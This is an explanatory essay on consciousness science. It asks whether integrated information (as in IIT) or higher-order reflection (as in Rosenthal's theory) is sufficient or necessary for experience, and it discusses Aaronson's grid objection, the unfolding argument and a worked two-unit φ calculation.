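# Integration and reflection as conditions for consciousness: whether either is sufficient and whether both are needed

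## What are integration and reflection?

Researchers have proposed integration and reflection to explain why some physical systems have experiences and others do not. A system is integrated when its parts depend on one another, so that the whole carries information the separate parts do not. Reflection is an umbrella term for the ways a system represents its own states. Some theorists hold that integration makes a system conscious whether or not the system represents itself. Others hold that a mental state becomes conscious only when the system represents itself as being in that state. Researchers have not settled whether either property is enough on its own or whether consciousness needs both.

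When a driver stops at a red light, the visual system combines a colour, a shape and a position into the sight of one lamp, which reaches memory, planning and the muscles of the right foot. The driver is also aware of seeing the lamp, and could say afterwards "I saw it turn red" as well as "it turned red". These usually happen together, so people rarely need to ask which of them makes the seeing an experience. The philosopher David Armstrong drew attention to an exception, drivers who "come to" after a stretch on automatic pilot, unaware of most of the road behind them. They must have been seeing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* points out, or they would have crashed. Armstrong took such seeing to be unconscious, but an opponent can answer that the driver experienced the road and forgot it at once.

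*Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) describes a known problem for integration theories and another for reflection theories. Critics of integration theories have pointed to highly integrated systems that few people would consider conscious. Reflection theories have not explained why some representations of one's own states feel like something and others do not.

### Experience, wakefulness, report and introspection

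The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which a system has when there is something it is like for it to be in a particular state. "Experience" means the same thing. In *Theories of consciousness*, Seth and Bayne (2022) acknowledge that every definition is circular, and they convey the idea by contrasting what it is like to have a headache with what it is like to smell coffee.

Wakefulness is a condition of the whole creature. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, distinguish it from the consciousness of particular mental states, since a person who is wide awake still perceives some things subliminally. They add that lizards and frogs may be awake without having any conscious mental states. Conversely, a dreamer has experiences while asleep.

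Report is the usual evidence for experience, but a 1960 experiment by George Sperling gives a reason not to equate the two. In the experiment, which Sergent and de Vignemont (2026) recount in *Consciousness*, participants briefly saw three rows of four letters. When they tried to name all the letters after they had vanished, they managed about four. But if a tone then indicated which row to name, they could name the letters in that row, whichever it was. The philosopher Ned Block and others conclude that people can experience more than they can report. Their opponents reply that an event after the letters have gone may still change what people consciously see. The dispute continues. Report is also no help in studying experience in infants or most animals.

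Introspection is deliberate, conscious attention to one's own mental states. A toothache hurts whether or not its owner stops to study it.

Researchers do mix these things up. Block (2001) read a journal issue whose contributors seemed to be converging on one theory. He found that they were using three different concepts of consciousness, and argued that the theory made much more sense for one concept than for the other two.

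### The three main theories

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, proposed that consciousness corresponds to a system's capacity to integrate information. The current version of integrated information theory (IIT) identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects within the system that has it. The theory covers any physical system, living or not, and its measure of integration is called Φ (phi).

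According to higher-order theories, seeing red is conscious only if the perceiver also has a representation to the effect of "I am seeing red". That representation is higher-order because it is about a mental state, whereas a representation of a lamp is first-order.

The neuroscientist Bernard Baars originated global workspace theory, in which a content is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The theory's neural version ties this to "ignition", a sudden, self-sustaining surge of activity. Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019), in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, class the theory as first-order because wide availability does not require representing one's own states.

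### Three things called integration

The word "integration" covers at least three processes or properties, and evidence about one of them may have no bearing on the others.

**Binding** joins separate features, such as a lamp's redness and roundness, into one percept. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, distinguish this functional binding, which can happen without any experience, from the unity of experience itself. Unity can also occur without binding, as when a driver perceives the lamp and a song on the radio as separate things within a single experience. A theory has to explain this unity. A brain process that combines information is at most a candidate explanation, and calling both the process and the unity "integration" can make a barely started explanation look complete.

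**Global broadcast** makes one selected content available to many specialised processes. This is the integration that matters in workspace theory, and *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* uses the word in this sense when it describes conscious access as a product of global integration. Broadcast makes processing more flexible. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains that it lets otherwise separate processes share and recombine information, and pass it on to the circuits for speech. But broadcast can run one way, as when a station announcer reaches every loudspeaker on the platform and the loudspeakers have no influence on one another or on the announcer.

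Φ measures **causal irreducibility**. The present state of a whole system fixes something about its state a moment earlier and a moment later, and Φ is roughly how much of that is lost when one treats the system as separate parts. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, illustrate this with a flat grid of simple units, each of which affects its neighbours. Cutting any connected patch of the grid in two severs some connections, so information about the next state is lost. Treating two patches with no direct connection as separate loses nothing, so together they do not count as a single unit.

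Binding and broadcast are things a brain does at a particular moment. Causal irreducibility depends on what the parts could do to one another, and Fazekas, Cleeremans and Overgaard (2023), in *A construct-first approach to consciousness science*, note that IIT does not require the parts to be active at all. A brain scan showing widespread activity in response to a seen stimulus is therefore direct evidence about broadcast but, at best, indirect evidence about causal irreducibility (Φ).

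### Four things called reflection

**Unconscious higher-order representation** is the kind that most higher-order theories require. It takes no effort, and the person does not notice it. According to the entry on higher-order theories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, if the representation "I am seeing red" also had to be conscious, it would need a further representation directed at it, and so on without end. Theorists posit these states to explain experience and do not claim to find them by introspection.

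**Metacognition** is the monitoring and judging of one's own mental processes. A driver who is unsure whether the light has changed and looks again is using it. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, reports that some define it as thinking about one's thinking and others as only the regulation of thinking by feedback. Small children illustrate the difference. Infants of 12 and 18 months monitor their errors and act on their confidence, and 20-month-olds turn to an adult for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, although they do not yet talk about their mental states.

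Metacognition is also distinct from awareness of seeing. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* describes people who judged the orientation of low-contrast stimuli and were confident that their answers were correct, but reported not seeing the stimuli. They had a higher-order state about their performance but apparently none about their perception.

**A self-model** is a system's representation of itself as a whole, which it uses to predict or control what it does. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a self-model account, in which the brain settles on one unified model of the world that includes a model of the brain itself. A robot that tracks its own arm to avoid hitting it has a partial self-model, but it need not represent any of its perceptions as perceptions.

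**Introspection** is the most demanding of the four. Sackur (2026) defines it in *Introspection* as the explicit part of metacognitive monitoring, the ability to express the results of that monitoring. The expression need not be verbal, since experimenters have given macaques a way to signal whether they have the impression of seeing something. Brown and colleagues add that introspection, as the term is typically used, is intentional and effortful.

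One argument against higher-order theories fails because it confuses two of these meanings. The argument is that experience, on such a theory, requires reflection, and one-year-olds cannot reflect on their own minds, so the theory implies that they have no experiences, which is hard to believe. The first premise is plausible if reflection means unconscious higher-order representation, and the second if it means introspection, so the conclusion does not follow. Brown and colleagues attribute much criticism of higher-order theories to critics reading "thought", "self" and "introspection" in a richer sense than the theory needs. To repair the argument, a critic would have to show that one-year-olds lack even unconscious higher-order representations, and the fact that they don't talk about their own minds does not show this. A defender who cites infants' error monitoring makes the same mistake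 in reverse, because a feedback loop can correct mistakes without representing any state as a state of oneself.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for experience if there is no experience without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees experience. Fuel, for example, is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient. One clear counterexample refutes either kind of claim. The conjunctive view is that integration and reflection are each necessary. Someone who accepts it can still deny that the two together are sufficient, because experience might also require a third condition.

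Higher-order theorists start from the transitivity principle, which says that having a conscious mental state requires some awareness of having it. Many of them go further and say that a state is conscious because the right higher-order representation is about it, which makes that representation sufficient as well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents the principle as a way of picking out what "conscious state" means, prior to any theory. If so, some awareness of one's conscious states is necessary by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme does not accept that starting point. He ties consciousness to feedback loops within sensory areas of the brain and allows for conscious sensations that the person cannot report or introspect. Rosenthal and Weisberg are right that the initial choice of concept does much to shape the resulting theory,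 and part of the disagreement about reflection is about that choice.

### Findings in humans and conditions for any system

Nearly all the usable evidence comes from humans, and it supports narrower claims than the theories make. Researchers look for the neural correlates of a conscious state, which Seth and Bayne define as the smallest set of neural events jointly sufficient for it. In practice, this means sufficient in a living human brain with everything else in place. Even in humans, the correlates are hard to isolate, because Sergent and de Vignemont warn that comparing seen with unseen stimuli also picks up earlier brain activity that made seeing the stimulus more likely, and later activity involved in answering the experimenter's question.

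Barrett and colleagues summarise experiments that used magnetic pulses to stimulate the brain. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, the brain's electrical response stays near the site of stimulation and is similar at every electrode. In people who are awake, it spreads further and varies more. IIT inspired this work, and the results are strong evidence that some form of integration goes with consciousness in humans. They do not establish that Φ and consciousness are the same thing everywhere, because nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system and the results arguably fit workspace theory equally well. Barrett and colleagues therefore distinguish "weak" IIT, the search for correlates of consciousness in particular experimental settings, from "strong" IIT, the claim that experience is identical to the theory's quantities in any system.

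The same caution applies to reflection. Brown and colleagues cite studies in which disrupting activity in brain areas for high-level cognition changed subjective aspects of perception. These studies show something about how human brains produce experience, but a differently built system might not need those areas or the functions they serve. Conscious humans have integrated brains, self-monitoring and living bodies together, so correlations in humans cannot by themselves show which of these another kind of system would need. *against the search for a general theory of consciousness* goes further and argues that a theory covering every kind of system is unattainable. A reader who accepts that can still ask whether integration or reflection is sufficient, but only for humans or another specific kind of system.

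### Four combinations

The possible combinations make a two-by-two table. Integration here means causal irreducibility, and reflection means any representation by a system of its own states.

| | Reflection present | Reflection absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Integration present** | A driver who is awake and aware of seeing a red light | A grid of simple units, each affecting its neighbours |
| **Integration absent** | A program with a model of itself, running on a conventional serial computer | The cerebellum, taken on its own |

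The driver has experiences, as every theory in the dispute predicts, so this case cannot favour one sufficiency claim over another. But if another system, like the driver, had both integration and reflection, and yet had no experience, it would refute the claims that either property is sufficient alone and that the two are sufficient together.

Tononi began by asking why the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, does not generate consciousness while the cortex and thalamus do. According to IIT, the cerebellum integrates too little information. Higher-order theorists look for higher-order representations elsewhere, mainly in the prefrontal cortex. On these accounts the cerebellum lacks both integration and reflection, so its lack of experience is compatible with either being sufficient but cannot show whether either is. If the cerebellum turned out to have experiences despite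 lacking both properties, neither would be necessary.

The computer program is a candidate for reflection without integration because, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* explains, integration in IIT depends on the hardware. The software's logic may be highly integrated and recursive while the physical causes and effects in the chip that runs it are not integrated. If such a program had experiences, that would support the claim that reflection is sufficient and show that causal irreducibility is not necessary. If it had none, its kind of reflection would not be sufficient. Higher-order theorists could still reply that a self-model is the wrong kind of reflection, and that the program lacks the representation of its own perceptions that their theory requires.

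The grid is the opposite case, with integration but no reflection. If it has experience, this supports the claim that integration is sufficient and shows that reflection is not necessary. If it has no experience, integration is not sufficient. IIT attributes an experience of extended space to such a grid, because the overlaps among its connected patches have the same structure as the overlaps among regions of the visual field. The grid produces no reports or behaviour that could confirm or contradict this, so for now each side judges the case by its theory or by intuition.

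## Could integrated information be enough without reflection?

According to IIT, a grid of simple units can have an experience without representing anything about itself. Few people find this believable at first. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who founded the theory, reached this conclusion by reasoning from features of ordinary human experience, so assessing it has to begin with those features and the steps from them to the grid.

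### From experience to physical requirements

Proponents of IIT start from experience, whereas most researchers start from the brain and ask how it produces experience. They look for properties that every experience must have, then ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) presents the current version. It begins with the claim that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having the experience of doubting. It then adds five properties, called axioms, and illustrates them with a person who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person. It is this specific experience and not another. The left and right halves of the scene appear together in a single experience. The scene includes what is in front of the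 person but not the wall behind their head. It also has a structure, since the body lies on the bed and the bed stands in the room.

Each axiom has a matching postulate, a requirement for the set of physical units that supports the experience (the substrate). The postulates concern the units' cause-effect power, which is their ability to affect something and be affected by it.

| | Every experience... | The substrate's cause-effect power... |
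|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsicality** | exists for itself | operates within the substrate |
| **Information** | is specific | picks out one particular cause and effect |
| **Integration** | is a whole | is irreducible to that of separate groups of units |
| **Exclusion** | is definite, with neither less nor more in it | belongs to one definite set of units, the most irreducible one |
| **Composition** | has a structure of distinctions and relations | has a structure of overlapping causes and effects |

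Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axiom to postulate an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction, so a critic can accept an axiom while rejecting the inference. A computer file can describe a circle without being round, so perhaps a brain can produce a unified experience without being physically irreducible. The file, however, has someone outside it to interpret it as a circle. Tononi and Boly argue in *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists* that a person dreaming of a friend's face has closed eyes and no outside interpreter, so whatever makes it a dream of that face must be in the brain at that moment. This is a good reason to look inside the brain, but a brain has many properties at any given moment, and the argument does not show that irreducibility is the one that matters.

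Many overlapping sets of neurons in one brain are irreducible to some degree. Under the exclusion postulate, only the set with the most integrated information, which proponents call a complex, has an experience. Tononi and Boly expect the main human complex to lie towards the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense grids. Much of the prefrontal cortex, at the front, seems to consist of loosely coupled modules, which would leave it outside the main complex.

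The last step is to identify an experience with the structure of causes and effects within the complex. Every feature of how the experience feels must correspond to some feature of that structure, and nothing beyond the structure is needed for the experience.

### Why the theory does not require reflection

Albantakis and colleagues hold that the postulates are sufficient for consciousness as well as necessary, because no other property of experience is essential. They consider several other properties, including a sense of self and the distinction between subject and object. They argue that one can conceive of an experience lacking any one of these, and that people have such experiences when dreaming, meditating or taking drugs. If an experience can lack a sense of self, its substrate does not have to supply one.

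Tononi and Boly do not treat the intrinsicality axiom as a requirement for reflection, although its statement that an experience exists "for itself" may suggest one. They do not mean that a separate entity has the experience, much less a self with a concept of itself or a life story. The corresponding postulate requires only that the units affect one another.

In the theory, reflection is something an experience can contain. Tononi and Boly treat the self as a high-level concept, like the concept of a face. A pain in the fingertip may combine a burning quality, a location and the concept "myself". On this view, seeing red is already an experience, and thinking "I am seeing red" adds to what it contains. Tononi and Boly describe introspection as "pinging": some neurons in the complex send signals through loops in the prefrontal cortex to other neurons in the complex, and the strength of the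 response gives the answer. The loops are outside the complex, so they influence experience without being part of it, as the blood supply does.

The theory predicts that activity confined to early sensory areas within the complex should be enough for a simple visual experience, with no higher-order monitoring. Higher-order theorists would dispute this, and Tononi and Boly acknowledge that it is controversial. They also leave open whether a driver who is deep in conversation and pays no attention to the road sees it without noticing, stops experiencing it, or has a consciousness that splits into one that talks and one that drives. On their account, the answer depends on which neurons belong to which complex, not on whether the driver represents the seeing as seeing.

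However, the argument from conceivable experiences does not count against the kind of reflection that most higher-order theorists have in mind. A meditator who loses all sense of self shows that an experience need not be about a self. But these theorists posit an unconscious representation of the seeing, which would not show up in the meditator's experience anyway. Something can be necessary for an experience without being part of its content, as oxygen is for every human experience.

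A proponent of IIT can answer that oxygen only keeps the substrate working, and that higher-order representations, if humans turn out to need them, do the same. But this answer assumes the disputed claim that experience is identical to the complex's cause-effect structure. The case for sufficiency without reflection therefore depends on that identity, and the survey of conceivable experiences adds little support.

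### A calculation with two units

A simplified measure conveys what it means for a whole to carry information that its parts do not. It takes the information that the whole system's present state carries about the whole's next state, and subtracts what each part's present state carries about that same part's next state:

φ = I(whole now; whole next) − sum of I(part now; same part next)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

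Suppose a system has two units, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. At the next step, both units take the value A XOR B, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they are the same. All four starting states are equally likely.

| A and B now | A and B next |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The next state is 0, 0 half the time and 1, 1 the other half, so it has one bit of uncertainty. The two present values together determine the next state exactly, so the whole carries 1 bit. If we know only that A is 0, we know that A's next value will match B's present value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing that A is 1 is no more help. A therefore carries 0 bits about its own next value, and so does B, which gives φ = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit.

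If each unit kept its own value, the two units would be separate systems. The whole would carry 2 bits and each part 1 bit, so φ would be 0. The XOR pair has a positive φ, although nothing in it represents one of its states as its own. It does carry information about its next state, but so does any system whose present affects its future.

The simplified measure can be negative, which makes no sense for an amount of integration. Suppose that A and B always start out equal and each keeps its value. The whole then carries 1 bit and each part also carries 1 bit, so φ is 1 − 2 = −1.

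The theory's own calculation is more elaborate. Albantakis and colleagues evaluate the particular state a system is in, whereas the simplified measure averages over all its states. They consider the state's possible causes as well as its effects, and treat every possible state as equally likely beforehand. They test for irreducibility by comparing the intact system with versions in which connections between groups of units are cut. They use the cut that makes the least difference, because a system that can be cut somewhere with little effect is poorly integrated. This gives φ for one set of units. They must then repeat the calculation for every overlapping set, and for coarser and finer units and time steps, and keep the maximum.

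That procedure identifies the complex. A second quantity, capital Φ, measures how much consciousness the complex has. Any group of units within the complex may specify its own cause and effect, which proponents call a distinction. Distinctions may overlap, and proponents call an overlap a relation. Φ is the sum of the φ values of all the distinctions and relations, and it can grow extremely fast as units are added. According to Tononi and Boly, a complex of two units has at most 3 distinctions and 7 relations, and its Φ can reach 14. A complex of four units has at most 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations, and its Φ can reach about 5,000.

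### Aaronson's expander graphs and Tononi's grid

If integration is sufficient, then anything with enough of it is conscious, however simple it is in other respects. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out to find a simple system with a high degree of integration (Φ). In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he allows that a high Φ may be one of many necessary conditions for consciousness but denies that it is sufficient.

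He used an early definition of Φ. To calculate it, one divides a system's variables into two groups and measures how much each group's outputs vary when its own inputs are held fixed and the other group's are randomised. Φ is the sum of these two measurements for the division that makes the sum smallest relative to the size of the smaller group.

His system has *n* variables, each a whole number from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime number much larger than *n*. At each step the system treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at *n* points. For example, the numbers 2 and 3 give the polynomial 2 + 3x, whose values at x = 1 and x = 2 are 5 and 8. Both new numbers depend on both old ones. For any *n*, however the system is divided into two groups, each group's new values depend on the other group's old values as much as the groups'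 sizes allow.

This creates a technical problem because every division ties for the minimum and the definition does not specify which to use. Aaronson broke the tie by computing only half of the values and repeating each one. Φ is then (*n*/2) × log₂*p* bits, half of all the information the system can hold. He noted the irony of obtaining a large, well-defined Φ by making the system less integrated in the ordinary sense. If *n* were about a hundred trillion, which he thought existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates polynomials, as the error-correcting codes on DVDs do.

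The system does not have to connect every variable to every other, which one might object no physical device could do. Aaronson proposed using expander graphs, sparse networks in which any group of nodes on one side connects to a larger group on the other side, up to the size of the network. Three wires per gate can be enough, and the gates need only compute XOR. He added that the system need not run only from input to output, because its output can be fed back in repeatedly as the next input.

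In a reply quoted in Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted the conclusion and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. A square grid of 10,000 gates is 100 gates wide, so cutting it down the middle severs about 100 links, whereas cutting a line of 10,000 gates in two severs only one. Φ in the grid therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates and can exceed any chosen value if the grid is large enough, while Φ in the line stays tiny.

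Tononi defended this partly by challenging the appeal to common sense, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that some clear cases fix what a word means. A thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice is wrong, and in his view so is a theory that implies a mesh of gates is conscious. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because anyone can feel the difference between hot water and ice, but nobody has observed that a wall lacks experience.

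Tononi treats the cerebellum as evidence for the theory, because people can lose it with little effect on their consciousness and its structure is poorly suited to integration. Aaronson's stronger reply is to ask how Tononi knows that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness of its own. If Tononi can rely on common sense to rule that out, Aaronson can rely on it to rule out a conscious grid. If common sense is not good enough, the cerebellum is no evidence for the theory. Tononi can keep part of the evidence, because patients who lose their cerebellum can report that their experience has changed little. Those reports show which parts of the brain contribute to the patients' own experience. But a general claim that integration is sufficient for consciousness needs evidence about which physical systems have no experience at all, and the reports do not provide it.

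Tononi also tried to make the conscious grid seem less strange. He argued that someone looking at a blank wall is aware at once of countless locations and how far apart they are, and that a grid's cause-effect structure has the same pattern. Aaronson objected that a person's experience of a wall is different from an experience had by a wall. Tononi and Boly have since added evidence from brains. Much of the back of the cortex is organised like a grid. Damage to these areas removes the corresponding part of visual space, and electrical stimulation there can evoke sensations in matching locations. This makes it plausible that grids account for the spatial character of human experience. But these grids are parts of working human brains, and the evidence does not show that a grid on its own would experience anything.

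Barrett and colleagues offer a milder reading, in which the grid's Φ is high but its experience is minimal. A grid of inactive gates stays in the same state, so its experience would never change. It would consist of an empty spatial field, with no sense of time passing. This reading avoids the implication that a big grid has a grander inner life than a person. But it departs from Tononi's position, since Tononi and Boly take Φ as the quantity of consciousness and insist that even an experience of empty darkness is immensely rich.

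Aaronson later explained that he objected to a version of panpsychism that seemed arbitrary and selective, not to the general view that consciousness exists throughout nature. The philosopher Adam Pautz (2018) calls integrated information theory simple and elegant, but counts Aaronson's objection among the problems it faces. Anyone who holds that integration is sufficient must accept that systems like the grid have experience without showing any sign of it, based on a theory that researchers can check only in creatures that show many such signs.

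### Is reflection what the grid lacks?

Suppose that the grid has no experience. Integration is then not sufficient, but it does not follow that the missing ingredient is reflection.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in a comment under Aaronson's post that the definition of Φ could not be right because it left out self-reflection. By this he meant roughly that a higher-level process can interrupt an automatic lower-level one, and so in a sense reflects on it. He thought that the more such layers a system has, the more conscious it is. Among other readers of the post, James Cross suggested that consciousness needs living matter, and John Kubie complained that the theory concentrates on perception, leaves out the output side, and does not account for the boundary between self and world.

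The grid has no body, goals, memory, behaviour or representation of its own states, so it cannot show which of these is the missing ingredient. To show that it was reflection, one would need two systems that differed only in reflection, and good reason to think that only one of them had experiences.

Suppose we attach a small circuit that monitors the grid and interrupts it when too many gates switch on, then a second circuit that monitors the first. The system now fits Gowers's sketch, but few people who thought the plain grid unconscious would change their minds. Gowers did not offer his sketch as a full definition, and a higher-order theorist would say that the circuits do not represent the grid's states in the right way. They may be right, but then we can't use the intuition about the grid to work out what the right way is, and the theorist needs an independent argument for it.

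The grid is therefore weak support for the conjunctive view, on which consciousness needs both integration and reflection. Defenders of that view can explain why a grid would have no experience, but so can anyone who thinks consciousness needs life, or a body, or goals.

### The charge of mistaken identity

In 2022 Bjorn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf published a more general criticism, subtitled "A case of mistaken identity". They argued that Φ measures how effectively a network of specialised parts passes information around the whole, and that Tononi had mistaken this for consciousness. They pointed out that many networks do this well, including electrical power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks. They took these examples as evidence against the theory and criticised its proponents for accepting such systems as conscious.

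Tononi and several colleagues replied in the same journal that integrated information concerns what a system's present state specifies about its own causes and effects, and has nothing to do with messages passed from a sender to a receiver. The difference is clearest for neurons that are not firing. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, argue that a silent neuron can contribute to an experience because its silence makes some past and future states of the system more likely than others. If an experimenter disabled the same neuron, it would be just as silent but would contribute nothing, because it could not have fired. A cortex with almost no activity could therefore support an experience, although it would be sending hardly any messages.

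Exclusion, the principle that complexes never overlap, rules out one of the critics' examples. Tononi and Boly hold that a society cannot be conscious because each of its members already is. Exclusion alone doesn't settle whether power grids or circuit boards are conscious, since they have no conscious members. For them, the answer depends on calculations that nobody has done.

The reply corrects the critics' description of Φ, but their main question doesn't depend on that description. Why should this causal property be experience, when it might only accompany experience in human brains? The proponents' best answer is that the identity explains things about experience that rival theories don't address, such as why space feels extended. Tononi and Boly cite an experiment that tried to alter the feeling of space by changing connections in the brain. The experimenters repeatedly flashed two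 nearby spots together, which should briefly strengthen the connections between the neurons that respond to them. Afterwards, participants perceived the distance between two other, more widely separated spots as shorter. The theory predicts this result if only the connections changed and brain activity stayed the same. But Tononi and Boly say only that the activity was "presumably" unchanged. If the training did alter it, many theories could explain the result.

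### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog published an argument about recurrent networks, in which signals can return to units they have already passed through, and feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. The argument does not depend on intuitions about grids.

Any recurrent network that runs for a limited time has a feedforward equivalent. If the network runs for ten steps, one can "unfold" its loops by making ten copies of its units and arranging them in layers, where each layer does the work of one step and passes its results to the next. The layered network needs many more units, but it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. According to IIT, it has no integrated information as a whole, because later layers never affect earlier ones.

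An unfolded copy of a person's brain would answer every question and press every button as the person does. If IIT is true, the person has experiences and the copy has none. But experiments on consciousness rely on what participants say and do, so they couldn't detect this difference. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories like IIT are either false or scientifically untestable.

Tononi and Boly find the unfolding argument ironic, because proponents of IIT had used the same mathematical result years earlier to argue that two systems can do the same things without having the same experiences. They reply that the argument treats consciousness as a matter of what a system does. If consciousness is what each person finds through introspection, they see no reason why systems that behave the same way should share it. They would test IIT in humans, who can report their experiences, and then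 extend it to other systems, as scientists extend any well-supported explanation to cases they cannot observe.

This answers the charge that IIT must be false, but only partly answers the charge about testing. Recurrent wiring, behaviour and reports occur together in humans, so experiments on humans cannot separate IIT from a rival theory on which the same brains are conscious because of what they do. The two theories differ on whether the unfolded copy is conscious, but its reports would be the same whichever theory was right.

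Adding reflection as a condition does not avoid the difficulty. The copy would also report "I saw it, but I'm not sure", with the same confidence as the original. It therefore has reflection if reflection consists in such behaviour. But if reflection depends on how a system is organised inside, experimenters could not use the copy's reports to check for it, just as they could not use them to check for integration.

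### Whether Φ has a value for a brain

The claim that integration is sufficient also requires a system to have a definite amount of integration, and Barrett and colleagues argue that real systems don't. The theory's formulas use the probability of each next state given the present state alone, so the present state must contain everything relevant to what happens next. Many descriptions of a brain don't meet this requirement. For example, a neuron that fired a moment ago may be unable to fire again yet, so if we record only whether each neuron is firing now, two brains with the same recorded state may go on to do different things. When a description leaves out relevant history in this way, the formulas have no unique answer.

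A more detailed description might solve this in one case, but the theory requires comparing all possible descriptions, coarse and fine, to find the one with the most integration, and some of them will have the same defect. Barrett and colleagues add that the calculation does not work for quantities that vary continuously, such as a neuron's voltage, and that the most successful theories in physics describe nature in terms of continuous fields. They suggest rewriting IIT in terms of fields, but take no view on whether a revision can succeed.

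Tononi and Boly assume the opposite, that the world ultimately consists of a finite number of smallest units that change in discrete steps. If the present states of those units fix the probabilities of their next states, then also knowing their earlier states would not improve predictions at the finest level of description. Knowing earlier states could still improve predictions at coarser levels, and proponents need those levels because they expect the relevant units in the brain to be something like groups of neurons over tens of milliseconds.

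The problem affects what brain measurements can show. The perturbational complexity index, which scores the variety in the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, is the most successful measure that IIT has inspired. Barrett and colleagues insist that it is a proxy for Φ and not an approximation to it. Newton's laws approximate Einstein's because physicists can calculate how far apart the two predictions will be, but no formula connects the index to Φ. Various other proxies have moved in opposite directions when researchers made the same change to simple model systems. Tononi and Boly themselves call the index a crude proxy. So nobody can yet test the sufficiency claim by showing that a brain has a high Φ and no reflection, then asking whether its owner is conscious.

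Barrett and colleagues also doubt that IIT can capture metacognition, the sense of self or the capacity for suffering, all prominent in human consciousness. IIT's proponents have worked out detailed accounts of how we experience space and the flow of time, and Tononi and Boly propose that a sense of self has its own cause-effect structure, as a concept bound to the rest of an experience. Proponents have not yet derived that structure as they have for space. If they never do, IIT will be incomplete as a theory of human experience, but integration could still be enough for an experience without a sense of self. If they succeed, they will have explained what it is like to reflect, but a higher-order theorist could still maintain that consciousness first requires an unconscious form of reflection.

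## Could higher-order representation be enough without integration?

Most higher-order theorists think that experience requires an unconscious representation of one's own mental state, and many think that such a representation is also sufficient. If it is sufficient, a system that represents itself as seeing, hearing or feeling something could have experiences no matter how little its parts are integrated. The philosopher David Rosenthal has defended the best-known theory of this kind since the 1980s.

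### Rosenthal's argument

The argument starts from the existence of mental states that are not conscious. Rosenthal recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that before the late nineteenth century, philosophers widely assumed that every mental state is conscious. On that assumption, explaining what makes a state mental also explains what makes it conscious. But if some mental states are unconscious, something further must distinguish the conscious ones.

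D.F. is a patient with damage to both temporal lobes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she can only guess at the orientation of a slot, yet she posts letters through slots at random angles almost normally. Her brain must represent the angle for her hand to match it, but she apparently has no experience of it. A first-order representation therefore does not seem to be enough for experience. But the case does not show that D.F. lacks a higher-order representation in particular, because the information about the slot guides her hand without reaching her beliefs, and some first-order theorists hold that a perception is conscious when it is available to belief and thought.

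Rosenthal's next step is the transitivity principle, according to which a state is conscious only if one is in some way aware of being in it. Fred Dretske, a first-order theorist, offered a counterexample in which someone carefully examines two pictures, one of which has an extra spot, but notices no difference. Dretske argued that this person consciously saw the spot without being aware of seeing it. Rosenthal and others replied that one can be aware of seeing a spot without being aware that it is the difference between the pictures. The reply is good, and the example does not refute the principle.

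According to Rosenthal, this awareness consists of a thought to the effect of "I am seeing red". The thought must not come from conscious inference. Someone may conclude from sessions with a therapist that they want to kill their boss, and so have a thought about the desire, without feeling that desire. But Rosenthal allows unconscious inference. If a man's brain registers the spring in his step and he finds himself thinking that he is cheerful, his cheerfulness becomes conscious.

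Under the transitivity principle, a mental state is conscious only if the subject is aware of being in it. Higher-order theory adds that the right kind of awareness is sufficient. This doesn't follow from the principle, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient. Rosenthal defends the stronger claim on the grounds that it explains the difference between conscious and unconscious states, so his argument depends on how well the theory handles particular cases.

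### How an unconscious thought stops the regress

Rosenthal avoids an endless series of thoughts about thoughts by allowing the thought "I am seeing red" to be unconscious. If the driver at the red light introspects, a third-order thought, "I am thinking that I am seeing red", makes the second-order thought conscious too. The third-order thought is unconscious, so the series ends there.

This stops the regress, but it leaves open how an unconscious thought can turn an unconscious perception into an experience. Thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious. William Lycan, who once held that higher-order representations resemble perceptions, replied that a rock is not a mental state, so it is not the sort of thing that could become conscious. That explains why rocks are an exception, but not why a thought about a perception would make the perception conscious.

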